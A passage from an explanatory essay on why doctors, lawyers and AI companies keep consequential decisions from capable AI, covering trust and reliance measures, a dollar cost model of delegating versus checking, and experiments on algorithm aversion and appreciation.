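# Why professionals and AI companies keep high-stakes decisions from capable AI, and whether their distrust is calibrated

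## Trust, reliance and delegation

Doctors, lawyers and executives use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of their daily work, as do the companies that build it. But many of them still have a person make the consequential decisions about diagnoses, court filings, investments and the release of new models. Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of reluctance in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from that research.

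Many US physicians use AI, but far fewer use it to assist diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% named at least one use of AI in their practice. The Association's headline figure of about four in five also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, although diagnostic ability was one of the two areas where physicians expected the most benefit. Part of the gap may arise because some practices don't have a diagnostic tool. Assisted diagnosis also leaves the decision with the doctor, so even the 17% may not have delegated anything.

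The person or body that owns a decision is its *principal*. Owning a decision means having permission to commit, which Hill (2026) calls authority in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*. It usually also brings *accountability*, which means having to answer for the decision and bear legal, professional or reputational penalties if it goes wrong. A principal can decide alone, pass the decision to another person, or bring in an AI in one of two quite different ways.

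An AI's output is *advice* when a person considers it before deciding what to do. A dermatologist takes advice when she photographs a mole, reads the AI's output ("probably melanoma"), looks again, and decides whether to order a biopsy. *Delegation* means letting the output take effect without a person approving it, as when a clinic sets its software to send patients home whenever the output reads "benign", with no doctor looking at the case. Likewise, a lawyer who asks for a draft brief is taking advice if she checks and signs it, but has delegated the filing if the system files it by itself. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that the New York courts' advisory committee on AI draws a similar line for judges, who may delegate drafting but not judgment. Some arrangements fall in between, such as when a doctor clicks "approve" on two hundred outputs an hour, which is formally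 taking advice but in effect delegation.

### Believing in a machine and acting on it

*Trust* is a belief about how well the AI will perform. *Reliance* is acting on its output, whatever one believes about it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) places the two at different points in a chain: beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See reserve the word "trust" for the attitude, but the belief matters most when judging whether someone is right to trust, because it is the part that can be accurate or inaccurate.

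Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option available. A customer might also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Williams points out that lawyers' professional rules barely mention trust, since law regulates conduct and not attitudes. The rules require lawyers to verify AI output in proportion to the tool and the task, however highly they think of the tool.

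Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor way to find out how they use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people follow AI when they should.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. A doctor who trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether someone trusts particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. A tool may summarise charts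 very well but do badly on rare skin diseases, so a single level of trust in "the AI" will be wrong for at least one of those jobs.

Seven years earlier, Parasuraman and Riley had named the corresponding failures of behaviour *misuse*, which is relying on automation too much, and *disuse*, which is neglecting or underusing it. They also used *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for what happens to the people left working in it. The standard examples of misuse are the Airbus A320 pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot was crashing the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers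 offered.

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often occur because designers forget how rare the thing they want to detect is. For example, if a disease affects 100 people in 100,000, and a detector catches 99% of the sick but wrongly flags 1% of the healthy, it will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. A nurse who comes to believe that about ten in eleven alarms are false is right. Whether she should ignore them depends on how much harm a missed case would do. Low reliance can therefore go with well-calibrated trust, even though the word "disuse" seems to blame the user.

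### Counting the errors separately

For AI advice, *over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *automation bias* is the habit of doing so. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the AI when it is right. To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have a person answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They set aside the four in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because if both said "benign" and the final answer is "benign", for example, nobody can tell whose judgment the person relied on.

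Two rates describe the rest, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR):

RAIR = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

RSR = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

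A perfect user of advice would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Scoring 100% on only one is trivial, because always following the AI gives a perfect RAIR and never following it gives a perfect RSR.

Suppose two doctors, Ames and Bell, each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with help from the same AI. Their initial answers are identical.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Ames finally right | Bell finally right |
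|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 9 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 78 | 78 |

Alone, each doctor gets 70% of cases right, and the AI gets 80%. With advice both doctors reach 78%, so by accuracy alone they seem equally good at using it. But Ames corrected only 9 of the 20 mistakes where the AI was right (a RAIR of 45%) and kept 9 of her 10 right answers where the AI was wrong (an RSR of 90%). Bell corrected 16 of 20 mistakes (80%) but kept only 2 of 10 right answers (20%). If the AI's errors tend to be missed cancers, Bell's patients are in much more danger than Ames's, and training that led Ames to accept more of the AI's advice would make Bell worse. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it combines the gains and losses from advice, yet it was the most common measure in the experiments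 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, used in 16 of the 22.

Bell doesn't tell good advice from bad. He follows the AI in 16 of the 20 disagreements where it is right and in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong, which is 80% both times. (Anyone who switches at a fixed rate regardless of the advice's quality will have a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 100%, as his do; Ames's add up to 135%.) Schemmer and colleagues conclude that a person who cannot detect the AI's errors should, as far as performance goes, always follow whichever is better on average, their own judgment or the AI's. Bell would get 80 right by always following the AI. Ames can tell good advice from bad to some extent, and would get 90 if she could do it perfectly. Her caution leaves her two short of the AI, as Bell is.

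Doctors' reliance on AI differed widely between two studies. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3% and a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6%. On the dermatology task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the average RAIR was 10% and the average RSR was 85%.

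Reliance figures from different studies may not be comparable, because about half of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older way of counting, which includes the cases where the person and the AI agreed. On that count, Ames over-relies in 11 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, or 55%, but this includes ten questions that she would have got wrong anyway. Schemmer's count excludes those ten, so she over-relies in one of the remaining ten cases.

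### Three explanations for the reluctance

A hospital or law firm may refuse to let a capable AI make decisions out of *calibrated distrust*, meaning that it knows the AI makes too many errors on the task, or errors that are too serious. If so, its reluctance should vary from task to task with the AI's record, and fade where that record becomes good.

Another reason to keep a decision is *accountability*. The principal may believe that the AI is as good as any colleague and still keep the decision, because a person will be penalised for a bad outcome, and someone who never checked or overrode the AI has a weak defence. In that case, reluctance to delegate should depend on the penalties and hardly change when the AI's error rate improves. An American Medical Association survey gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. When asked which regulatory actions would make them more likely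 to adopt AI, physicians ranked clear liability rules first on average.

The remaining explanation is *bias*, a mistake about AI. Its best-known form is *algorithm aversion*, preferring human judgment to an algorithm that is known to do better. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes this as especially likely after people have watched the algorithm err. The paper also notes that some users accept recommendations even when they are wrong, so a biased principal might delegate too much as easily as too little.

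These explanations can all be true at once. A surgeon may refuse to use a tool because she knows it does badly on unusual anatomy, expects to be the one in court if something goes wrong, and gives too much weight to one absurd output she remembers. Removing any one of these reasons might not visibly change her behavior. But the reasons differ in whether they justify her refusal. Good evidence of errors supports distrust, whereas a badly designed liability rule can make refusing prudent for her even if it leaves her patients worse off.

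### When nobody can say which answer was right

Everything so far assumes that someone can sort the AI's outputs into right and wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that nobody can do this for many important decisions. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. She takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the AI's claim about distance was perfectly calibrated, but we can infer very little from that about whether she decided well. Perhaps she should have turned back or waited for the fog to clear.

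Benk and Sokol's argument rests on a distinction from decision theory between *small-world* and *large-world* problems. In a small-world problem, the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences form a known list, even if some of the probabilities are unknown. In a large-world problem, the list is incomplete, and the goals may be unsettled too. They argue that calibration needs an "oracle" that judges whether outputs are correct. It also needs a fixed standard, and an AI that changes what its user wants changes the standard by which the user will later judge it. In their view, a better formal theory of reliance would not solve this, because such theories assume the known utilities and settled problem of a small world.

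The objection is good, but it applies to fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems and do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Their point also applies to people as much as to machines. If nobody can establish which answers to a question are correct, nobody can show that the executive answers it better than the AI does, and the claim that the AI isn't reliable enough becomes as hard to support as the claim that it is better. A principal who keeps such a decision needs another reason, such as accountability or the fact that the goals at stake are the principal's own. Personal and moral questions are the clearest examples because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, they may have no single objectively correct answer. An error rate cannot settle, for example, whether a patient should prefer a longer life or milder side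 effects.

The objection does not apply to decisions where the question is fixed in advance, the answer is known soon enough to be useful, and the same kind of case recurs often enough for someone to keep count. For example, a pathologist can examine a mole, and a clerk can check whether a cited case exists. When real cases give no quick answer, a principal can sometimes plant cases with known answers, which is the method of *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026). In its small organic chemistry demonstration, which was run only once, the AI missed two deviations at first and caught them on a recheck.

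Many professional tasks are only partly easy to check. Williams separates a legal draft's errors of commission, such as an invented citation or a misquoted source, from its errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can find errors of commission by checking the draft against the record, but nothing in the draft points to an omission, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. A right answer exists in both cases, but the *checking cost* (the time and money needed to find out whether an output is correct) can be a few minutes for the citation and as much as the original job for the missing precedent.

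## What a refusal to delegate can and cannot show

Checking cost is one of several costs that a principal has to weigh before handing over a decision. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who has three options: doing a task by hand, having an AI do it and checking the output, or having an AI do it and not checking. A simpler version in dollars is enough to show how the same refusal can have quite different causes. The expected cost of one case is:

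Person alone: h + eH(L + KH)

Unchecked AI: a + eA(L + KA)

Checked AI: a + v + eA(1 − d)(L + KA)

Here h and a are the costs of having a person or an AI do the work, and eH and eA are their error rates. L is the loss an error causes, whoever bears it. KH and KA are the penalties the decider personally suffers for an error by a person and by the AI. Checking the AI's work costs v and catches a share d of its errors. Using the AI counts as delegation if its work goes unchecked and as advice if it is checked.

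Suppose a decision takes $500 of a professional's time or $5 of computing, and a mistake does $100,000 of damage. The professional gets 2% of cases wrong and the AI gets 1% wrong. Checking the AI's work costs $150 and catches 80% of its errors, and nobody faces a personal penalty for mistakes. On average, a decision by the professional costs $500 plus 2% of $100,000, or $2,500. Unchecked AI costs $5 plus 1% of $100,000, or $1,005. Checking reduces the AI's error rate to 0.2%, so checked AI costs $155 plus $200, or $355.

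Three variations each change one thing. In the first, the decider stands to lose $20,000 over her own mistake but $200,000 over a mistake by an AI. In the second, the decider faces no penalties, but her AI actually gets 3% of cases wrong. In the third, the decider has the good AI but wrongly believes that it gets 3% wrong.

| Decider's situation | Person alone | Unchecked AI | Checked AI |
|---|---|---|---|
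| No penalties, AI errs in 1% of cases | $2,500 | $1,005 | $355 |
| Penalties of $20,000 and $200,000 | $2,900 | $3,005 | $755 |
| No penalties, AI errs in 3% of cases | $2,500 | $3,005 | $755 |
| No penalties, decider wrongly believes 3% | $2,500 | $3,005 | $755 |

The last three deciders all rank checked AI first, the person alone second and unchecked AI last, although one is worried about accountability, one has calibrated distrust and one is biased.

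Even the decider in the first row keeps a person in charge. She faces no penalty and knows that the AI makes half as many mistakes as she does, but spending $150 on checking saves her $800 in expected losses. She would stop checking only if it cost more than $800 or if the AI's error rate fell below about 0.19%. So when a hospital has doctors approve every AI output, the only reason may be that checking costs less than the mistakes it prevents.

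The reasons for a refusal matter more where checking isn't practical, as when a legal brief might be missing a precedent. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, who writes medical summaries for injury cases, commented that correcting an AI's summaries takes much longer than writing them from scratch. Without checking, the choice is between the person and the AI alone, and only the decider in the first row would delegate. Leaving personal penalties aside, the penalized decider and the mistaken one each waste $1,495 per case by refusing, while the decider whose AI really is worse saves $505.

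### One choice, many possible reasons

Economists have the same difficulty whenever they try to infer motives from choices. Manski (2004) illustrates it in *Measuring Expectations* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. But a purely selfish proposer will also offer half if he thinks smaller offers are too likely to be refused. Manski works through six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs, and four of the six offer exactly half.

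In the AI example, unchecked AI costs $3,005 whenever the believed error rate times the total loss (L + KA) is $3,000. An error rate of 3% with no penalty gives $3,000, but so does 2% with a penalty of $50,000, or 1.5% with a penalty of $100,000. A real surgeon probably has both a bit too much distrust and some fear of a lawsuit.

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, describe a close parallel. An employer may offer one group lower wages out of dislike, an accurate belief about the group's productivity, or a mistaken one. A personal penalty is roughly analogous to dislike, because it can make someone refuse to delegate regardless of what she believes about the AI. Fewer than 7% of the economics papers they reviewed accounted for mistaken beliefs. The others risked attributing the effects of mistaken beliefs to dislike or to accurate beliefs. Research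 on AI can make the opposite error by treating every refusal of a better algorithm as a mistake.

Small differences in circumstances can also produce opposite behavior. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker's expected payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work she gives to the AI, so her best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. If the decider with penalties can't check the AI's work, she should decide alone when the AI errs in more than about 0.97% of cases. At an error rate of 1% she keeps every case, and at 0.9% she hands them all over. Two hospitals with nearly the same tool and the same legal risks could therefore have opposite policies without either making a mistake.

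A choice can also be rational for the worker and bad for her institution, because the two don't bear the same consequences. Huang and colleagues find that this mismatch mainly affects workers who are poor at catching the AI's errors. Such a worker may rationally delegate too much and check too little, which can leave her institution worse off than before she had the AI.

### Tests that separate the explanations

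Suppose again that checking is impractical, and that a new law removes the personal penalties while the AI stays the same. The decider who feared the penalties now compares $2,500 with $1,005, and delegates. The other two faced no penalties, so their decisions don't change. If someone instead shows all three an accurate record of the AI's errors, only the one with the mistaken belief changes her mind. A researcher could also compare each decider's results with those the AI would have produced.

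| Reason for refusing | Remove the penalties | Show an accurate track record | Compare the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Delegates | Still refuses | AI would have done better |
| Calibrated distrust | Still refuses | Still refuses | AI would have done worse |
| Bias | Still refuses | Delegates | AI would have done better |

If a decider has only one motive, any two columns are enough to tell the three explanations apart, but a single column is not. If a hospital with mixed motives starts delegating after its liability falls, penalties were part of why it had refused, but its doctors may still have mistaken beliefs about the AI.

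Liability is hard to vary on its own, because AI companies respond to it too. In the model from *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), physicians may use AI too little at intermediate levels of liability, because they fear the consequences for themselves. At high levels they may use it too much, because the liability has also pushed the AI company to invest in accuracy. Someone comparing two states with different malpractice laws might find more AI use in the stricter one and conclude that doctors don't mind liability. The comparison isolates doctors' response to liability only if the AI is equally accurate in both states, and accuracy is easier to hold fixed in an experiment.

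Bohren and colleagues tried something like the track-record test in their own field. In their experiment, employers made wage offers to workers who had taken a quiz, and offered Americans less than Indians although the two groups had done equally well. When the researchers asked the employers what scores they expected, they found that the employers mistakenly thought the Americans had done much worse, which explained most of the gap. The employers adjusted their offers once they saw the true averages. From the outcome data alone, they would have seemed to dislike Americans.

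But people may not fully take in a track record. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence) requires. If a decider's estimate starts at 3% and moves halfway to the true rate of 1%, it ends at 2%. Unchecked AI then costs $2,005, and she delegates. If her estimate starts at 5%, it ends at 3% and she still refuses, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that her belief was never mistaken.

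Manski's remedy is to ask people for their beliefs as probabilities. A hospital could ask its doctors how many of 1,000 scans the AI would misread, and compare their answers with an audit. If a doctor would misread 20 herself, correctly answers that the AI would misread 10, and still refuses to delegate, she must have some reason other than distrust. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 82% of participants delegated to whichever of two AI agents they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. People may therefore choose badly even when their choices make sense given their beliefs. Stated beliefs can mislead, because a doctor who is afraid of lawsuits may talk herself into believing that the AI is bad. Bohren and colleagues suggest then giving people the true figures, which should correct an honest mistake but probably not a rationalization.

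Comparing overrides with outcomes is difficult because researchers usually see the result of only one course of action. If a doctor admits a patient whom the software would have sent home, nobody learns how the patient would have done at home. The doctor may also have noticed something that isn't in the data. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which the decisions of doctors, judges and managers can still reveal systematic prediction mistakes, and derives a statistical test for such mistakes.

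Over-reliance is just as ambiguous. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) discusses an experiment in which some consultants had access to an AI that handled their task badly. They worked faster than the consultants without AI but were wrong more often. They may have trusted the AI too much, or seen little at stake and not bothered to check its answers. Lijo suggests that varying the stakes, or telling participants the AI's error rate, could distinguish these explanations.

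Lijo varied the stated error rate, but with an AI reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer was asked to check nine figures in each brief against company filings. When Lijo understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

Lijo's mathematical model also gives a reason to lean towards distrust. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold loses about 33 minutes per task, including the losses from missed errors. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only about seven minutes, in unnecessary checking. Both figures assume that the AI is bad enough for some checking to be worthwhile. A principal who doesn't know the error rate is therefore sensible to act on a fairly pessimistic guess,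 which an observer with better data could easily mistake for bias.

### What the cost model omits

The average loss per error doesn't show how bad the worst error could be. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 of the AI's errors cost about $50,000 and one costs $50 million. The average is still about $100,000, so every total in the first table stays the same. But at an error rate of 1%, the $50 million loss happens about once in 100,000 cases, and a hospital that runs the AI on 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of never seeing it. If one such loss would bankrupt the hospital, it has good reason to refuse a tool that a large insurer would accept.

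The formula also treats each case separately. A doctor's bad habit harms her own patients, but a flaw in a model used by 500 hospitals can harm patients in all of them in the same week. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two examples: the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, and a hypothetical AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale.

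False alarms make checking more expensive than the formula implies. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of the AI's correct outputs and redoes the work herself, the labor adds about $50 per case, and her own errors, at a 2% rate, add another $198. Checked AI then costs about $600 in the original example instead of $355, but it is still the cheapest option. Huang and colleagues also include the cost of redoing work when checking catches an error, but here that would add only about $20.

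Skill loss may matter more in the long run. Someone who only reviews an AI's work may gradually get worse at spotting its mistakes. If she catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, the cost of checked AI rises from $355 to $755, and her own error rate will probably rise too. In the comments at Understanding AI, one reader called training young lawyers the bigger challenge, while another rejected the idea that juniors have to learn by doing the work manually. These comments are weak evidence either way, but it is plausible that people lose skill when they only review.

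### Reluctance as evidence about AI

Forecasters might treat professionals' reluctance to delegate as evidence of how capable AI is, since doctors and lawyers know their own work and have tried the tools. By Bayes' rule, the strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely they are to withhold decisions from a poor AI than from a good one.

Suppose professionals and AI companies would withhold decisions from a poor AI 95% of the time and, because of liability and habit, from a good one 70% of the time. A forecaster who starts out thinking the AI is 50% likely to be poor should raise her estimate only to 58% after seeing them refuse to delegate (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70)), so she learns very little from the refusal. If they would withhold decisions from a poor AI 90% of the time but from a good one only 20% of the time, the same refusal should raise her estimate to 82%.

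Seeing them delegate would be much more informative in the first case. They would delegate 5% of the time with a poor AI and 30% of the time with a good one, so a decision to delegate would lower the probability that the AI is poor from 50% to 14%. Where heavy penalties discourage everyone from delegating, a decision to delegate therefore deserves more attention than a refusal.

Repeated refusals are weaker evidence when they aren't independent. Ten independent refusals, with likelihoods of 95% and 70%, would take the forecaster from 50% to about 95%. But ten hospitals in one state share the same malpractice law and often the same insurers, and some copy others, so the tenth refusal may add almost nothing. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) reports laboratory experiments on the mistakes people make when they learn from others' choices, and cautions researchers against assuming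 that such learning is rational. Forecasters could make those mistakes when interpreting hospitals' behavior, and hospitals could make them when watching each other.

So the forecaster needs to know how quickly institutions would adopt an AI that worked well. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks they would adopt it quickly. He wrote in June 2025 that the difficulty of getting normal humanlike labor out of the models, rather than stodgy management, had kept large companies from rebuilding their work around AI. If he is right about how companies behave, the figures are closer to 90% and 20%, and continued reluctance is good evidence of missing capabilities.

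Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly. They argue that AI methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products each have their own speed limit. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques with a small set of hand-picked variables. They conclude that adoption in these areas lags decades behind innovation and that safety is a major reason, since developers can't easily foresee how a complex model will behave outside its tests.

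Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a medical-records company. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made. They also describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what a system can do and what it does dependably. Self-driving cars, for instance, took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed. Regulators slow adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow adoption will remain normal wherever errors have serious consequences.

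Their account attributes reluctance to both calibrated distrust and ordinary institutional delay. If it is right, reluctance is fairly weak evidence about what AI can do, because hospitals would be slow to adopt even a good system. Reluctance would be better evidence about reliability. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

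The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) makes the strongest reply, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It adds that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and militaries. AI companies in particular face little regulation and are very good at using their own models, so hospitals' caution might not slow AI down at all.

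The reply is much more persuasive about use than about delegation. In its main medical example, a doctor types in a treatment plan and asks whether the AI sees any problems, which is a request for advice. The cost model predicts that advice will spread long before delegation does. With the original figures and no penalties, checked AI beats the person alone as long as the AI's error rate is below about 11.7%, but dropping the check is worthwhile only below 0.19%. The $200,000 penalty lowers that second threshold to one error in 1,600 cases. Between the two thresholds, an AI could improve greatly and come into nearly universal use while professionals still refused to let it decide. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption in safety-critical work is slow but rejects the wider "normal technology" view.

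The point about AI companies is harder to answer, because a forecaster can't infer the pace of AI research from what hospitals do. Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change how it works. Direct tests are better evidence of capability than adoption is. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested to Narayanan that they watch how well training on easily collected data, such as games, transfers to messier tasks, such as booking flights.

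Official policy may also be a poor guide to how much decision-making professionals have handed over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that when a person must approve every AI decision, usually either the person will start approving them without checking or the system will lose out to a less safe one that doesn't require approval. A hospital whose doctors approved every AI recommendation without checking it would still count as refusing to delegate.

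## Experiments on how people weigh AI advice

In the best-known experiments on the subject, reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to bet on a statistical model after seeing its forecasts, even though it forecast better than they did. This contradicts the track-record test's assumption that someone who underrates an algorithm will use it more after seeing how well it does.

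In the first of the five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. A model made the same predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, some made 15 forecasts and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for all ten of the next predictions, each worth $1 if it was within five percentiles of the student's actual rank. Participants who chose the model couldn't change its forecasts.

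The model was more accurate than the participants in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the admissions task and 90–97% larger on a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts across the five studies, 610 saw the model do better. As a group, the 741 were still less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing their own larger errors didn't discourage them from relying on their own forecasts in the same way.

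Oddly, feedback made participants' beliefs about the model more accurate, though they still overestimated both the model and themselves. In the first study, participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the true value 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%, and the actual figure, judging by the bonuses, was about 18%. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, when their own actual figure was about 14%.

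Even so, 37% is more than 32%, and most people who had seen the model perform still bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who were equally confident in the model and the human usually chose the human. A mistaken belief about error rates can't explain that choice. In the cost model, it looks more like a small extra penalty on the AI's errors, although nobody was going to punish these participants. The stakes were also tiny, since choosing wrongly in the first study cost an average of 40 cents.

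### The appeal of a small say

Much of this reluctance went away when people had some control over the forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a math test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students.

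The size of the adjustment people were allowed to make hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to ten percentiles, 71% with five, and 68% with two. A two-percentile adjustment could at best cut the average error from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5, and people with that allowance used only 1.3 percentiles on average. This doesn't look like calibrated distrust, since everyone had the same information about the model's errors and the adjustment could do little to reduce them. Participants who could adjust the model earned more, mainly because more of them used it.

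If professionals behave similarly, a hospital could get doctors to accept a tool by letting them override it, even if they rarely did. A doctor's insistence on making the final decision would then be weak evidence of how many errors she expects to catch.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 people's guesses.

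The researchers measured *weight on advice*, which is how far someone moves from their first guess towards the advice. A person who starts at 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 153 gives the advice a weight of 50%. The average weight was 45% when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Similar experiments on song popularity and romantic attraction gave the same result, although researchers in the field had predicted the reverse.

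Even the people who preferred the algorithm probably used it too little. Logg and colleagues note that people should generally give a single random stranger's advice a weight of about 50%. The advice in this experiment pooled hundreds of guesses, so it probably deserved more. People tend to discount all advice, and here they discounted the algorithm's advice less than human advice.

The findings of "aversion" and "appreciation" conflict much less than those names suggest. Participants in the weight experiment never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and most people in the earlier experiments also chose the model if they hadn't seen it perform. The people guessing weights were also only taking advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues had asked their participants whether to delegate. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, whereas most of the earlier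 studies made participants choose between a model and themselves. When Logg and colleagues offered that choice, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Dietvorst and colleagues also found people more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though this comparison is between separate studies. Much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in oneself.

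In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared lay people with 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than the lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Of the founding results, this one bears most directly on professionals, but it comes from a single experiment with a small group of experts, and the comparison alone doesn't show whether they distrusted algorithms in particular or advice of any kind.

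Later reviews suggest that people's willingness to use AI depends heavily on the task. In a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, described by MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as with sales forecasts. Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions have to hold. A patient who thinks her case is unlike anyone else's might therefore prefer a doctor even if she believes the AI is more accurate. The capability scores were people's ratings of how capable AI seemed in each context, so the finding links preferences to perceived capability, which may differ from AI's actual error rate.

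The aversion is small when averaged over many settings. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average effect of −0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation against AI. They argue that the resistance is changing quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. However, they studied consumers, so their results are weak evidence about professionals such as surgeons.

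### Physicians reading a language model's answers

The most detailed recent experiment with physicians is the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, published in August 2026. In it, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the AI's answer and the guideline or textbook passages it had cited. They marked whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own.

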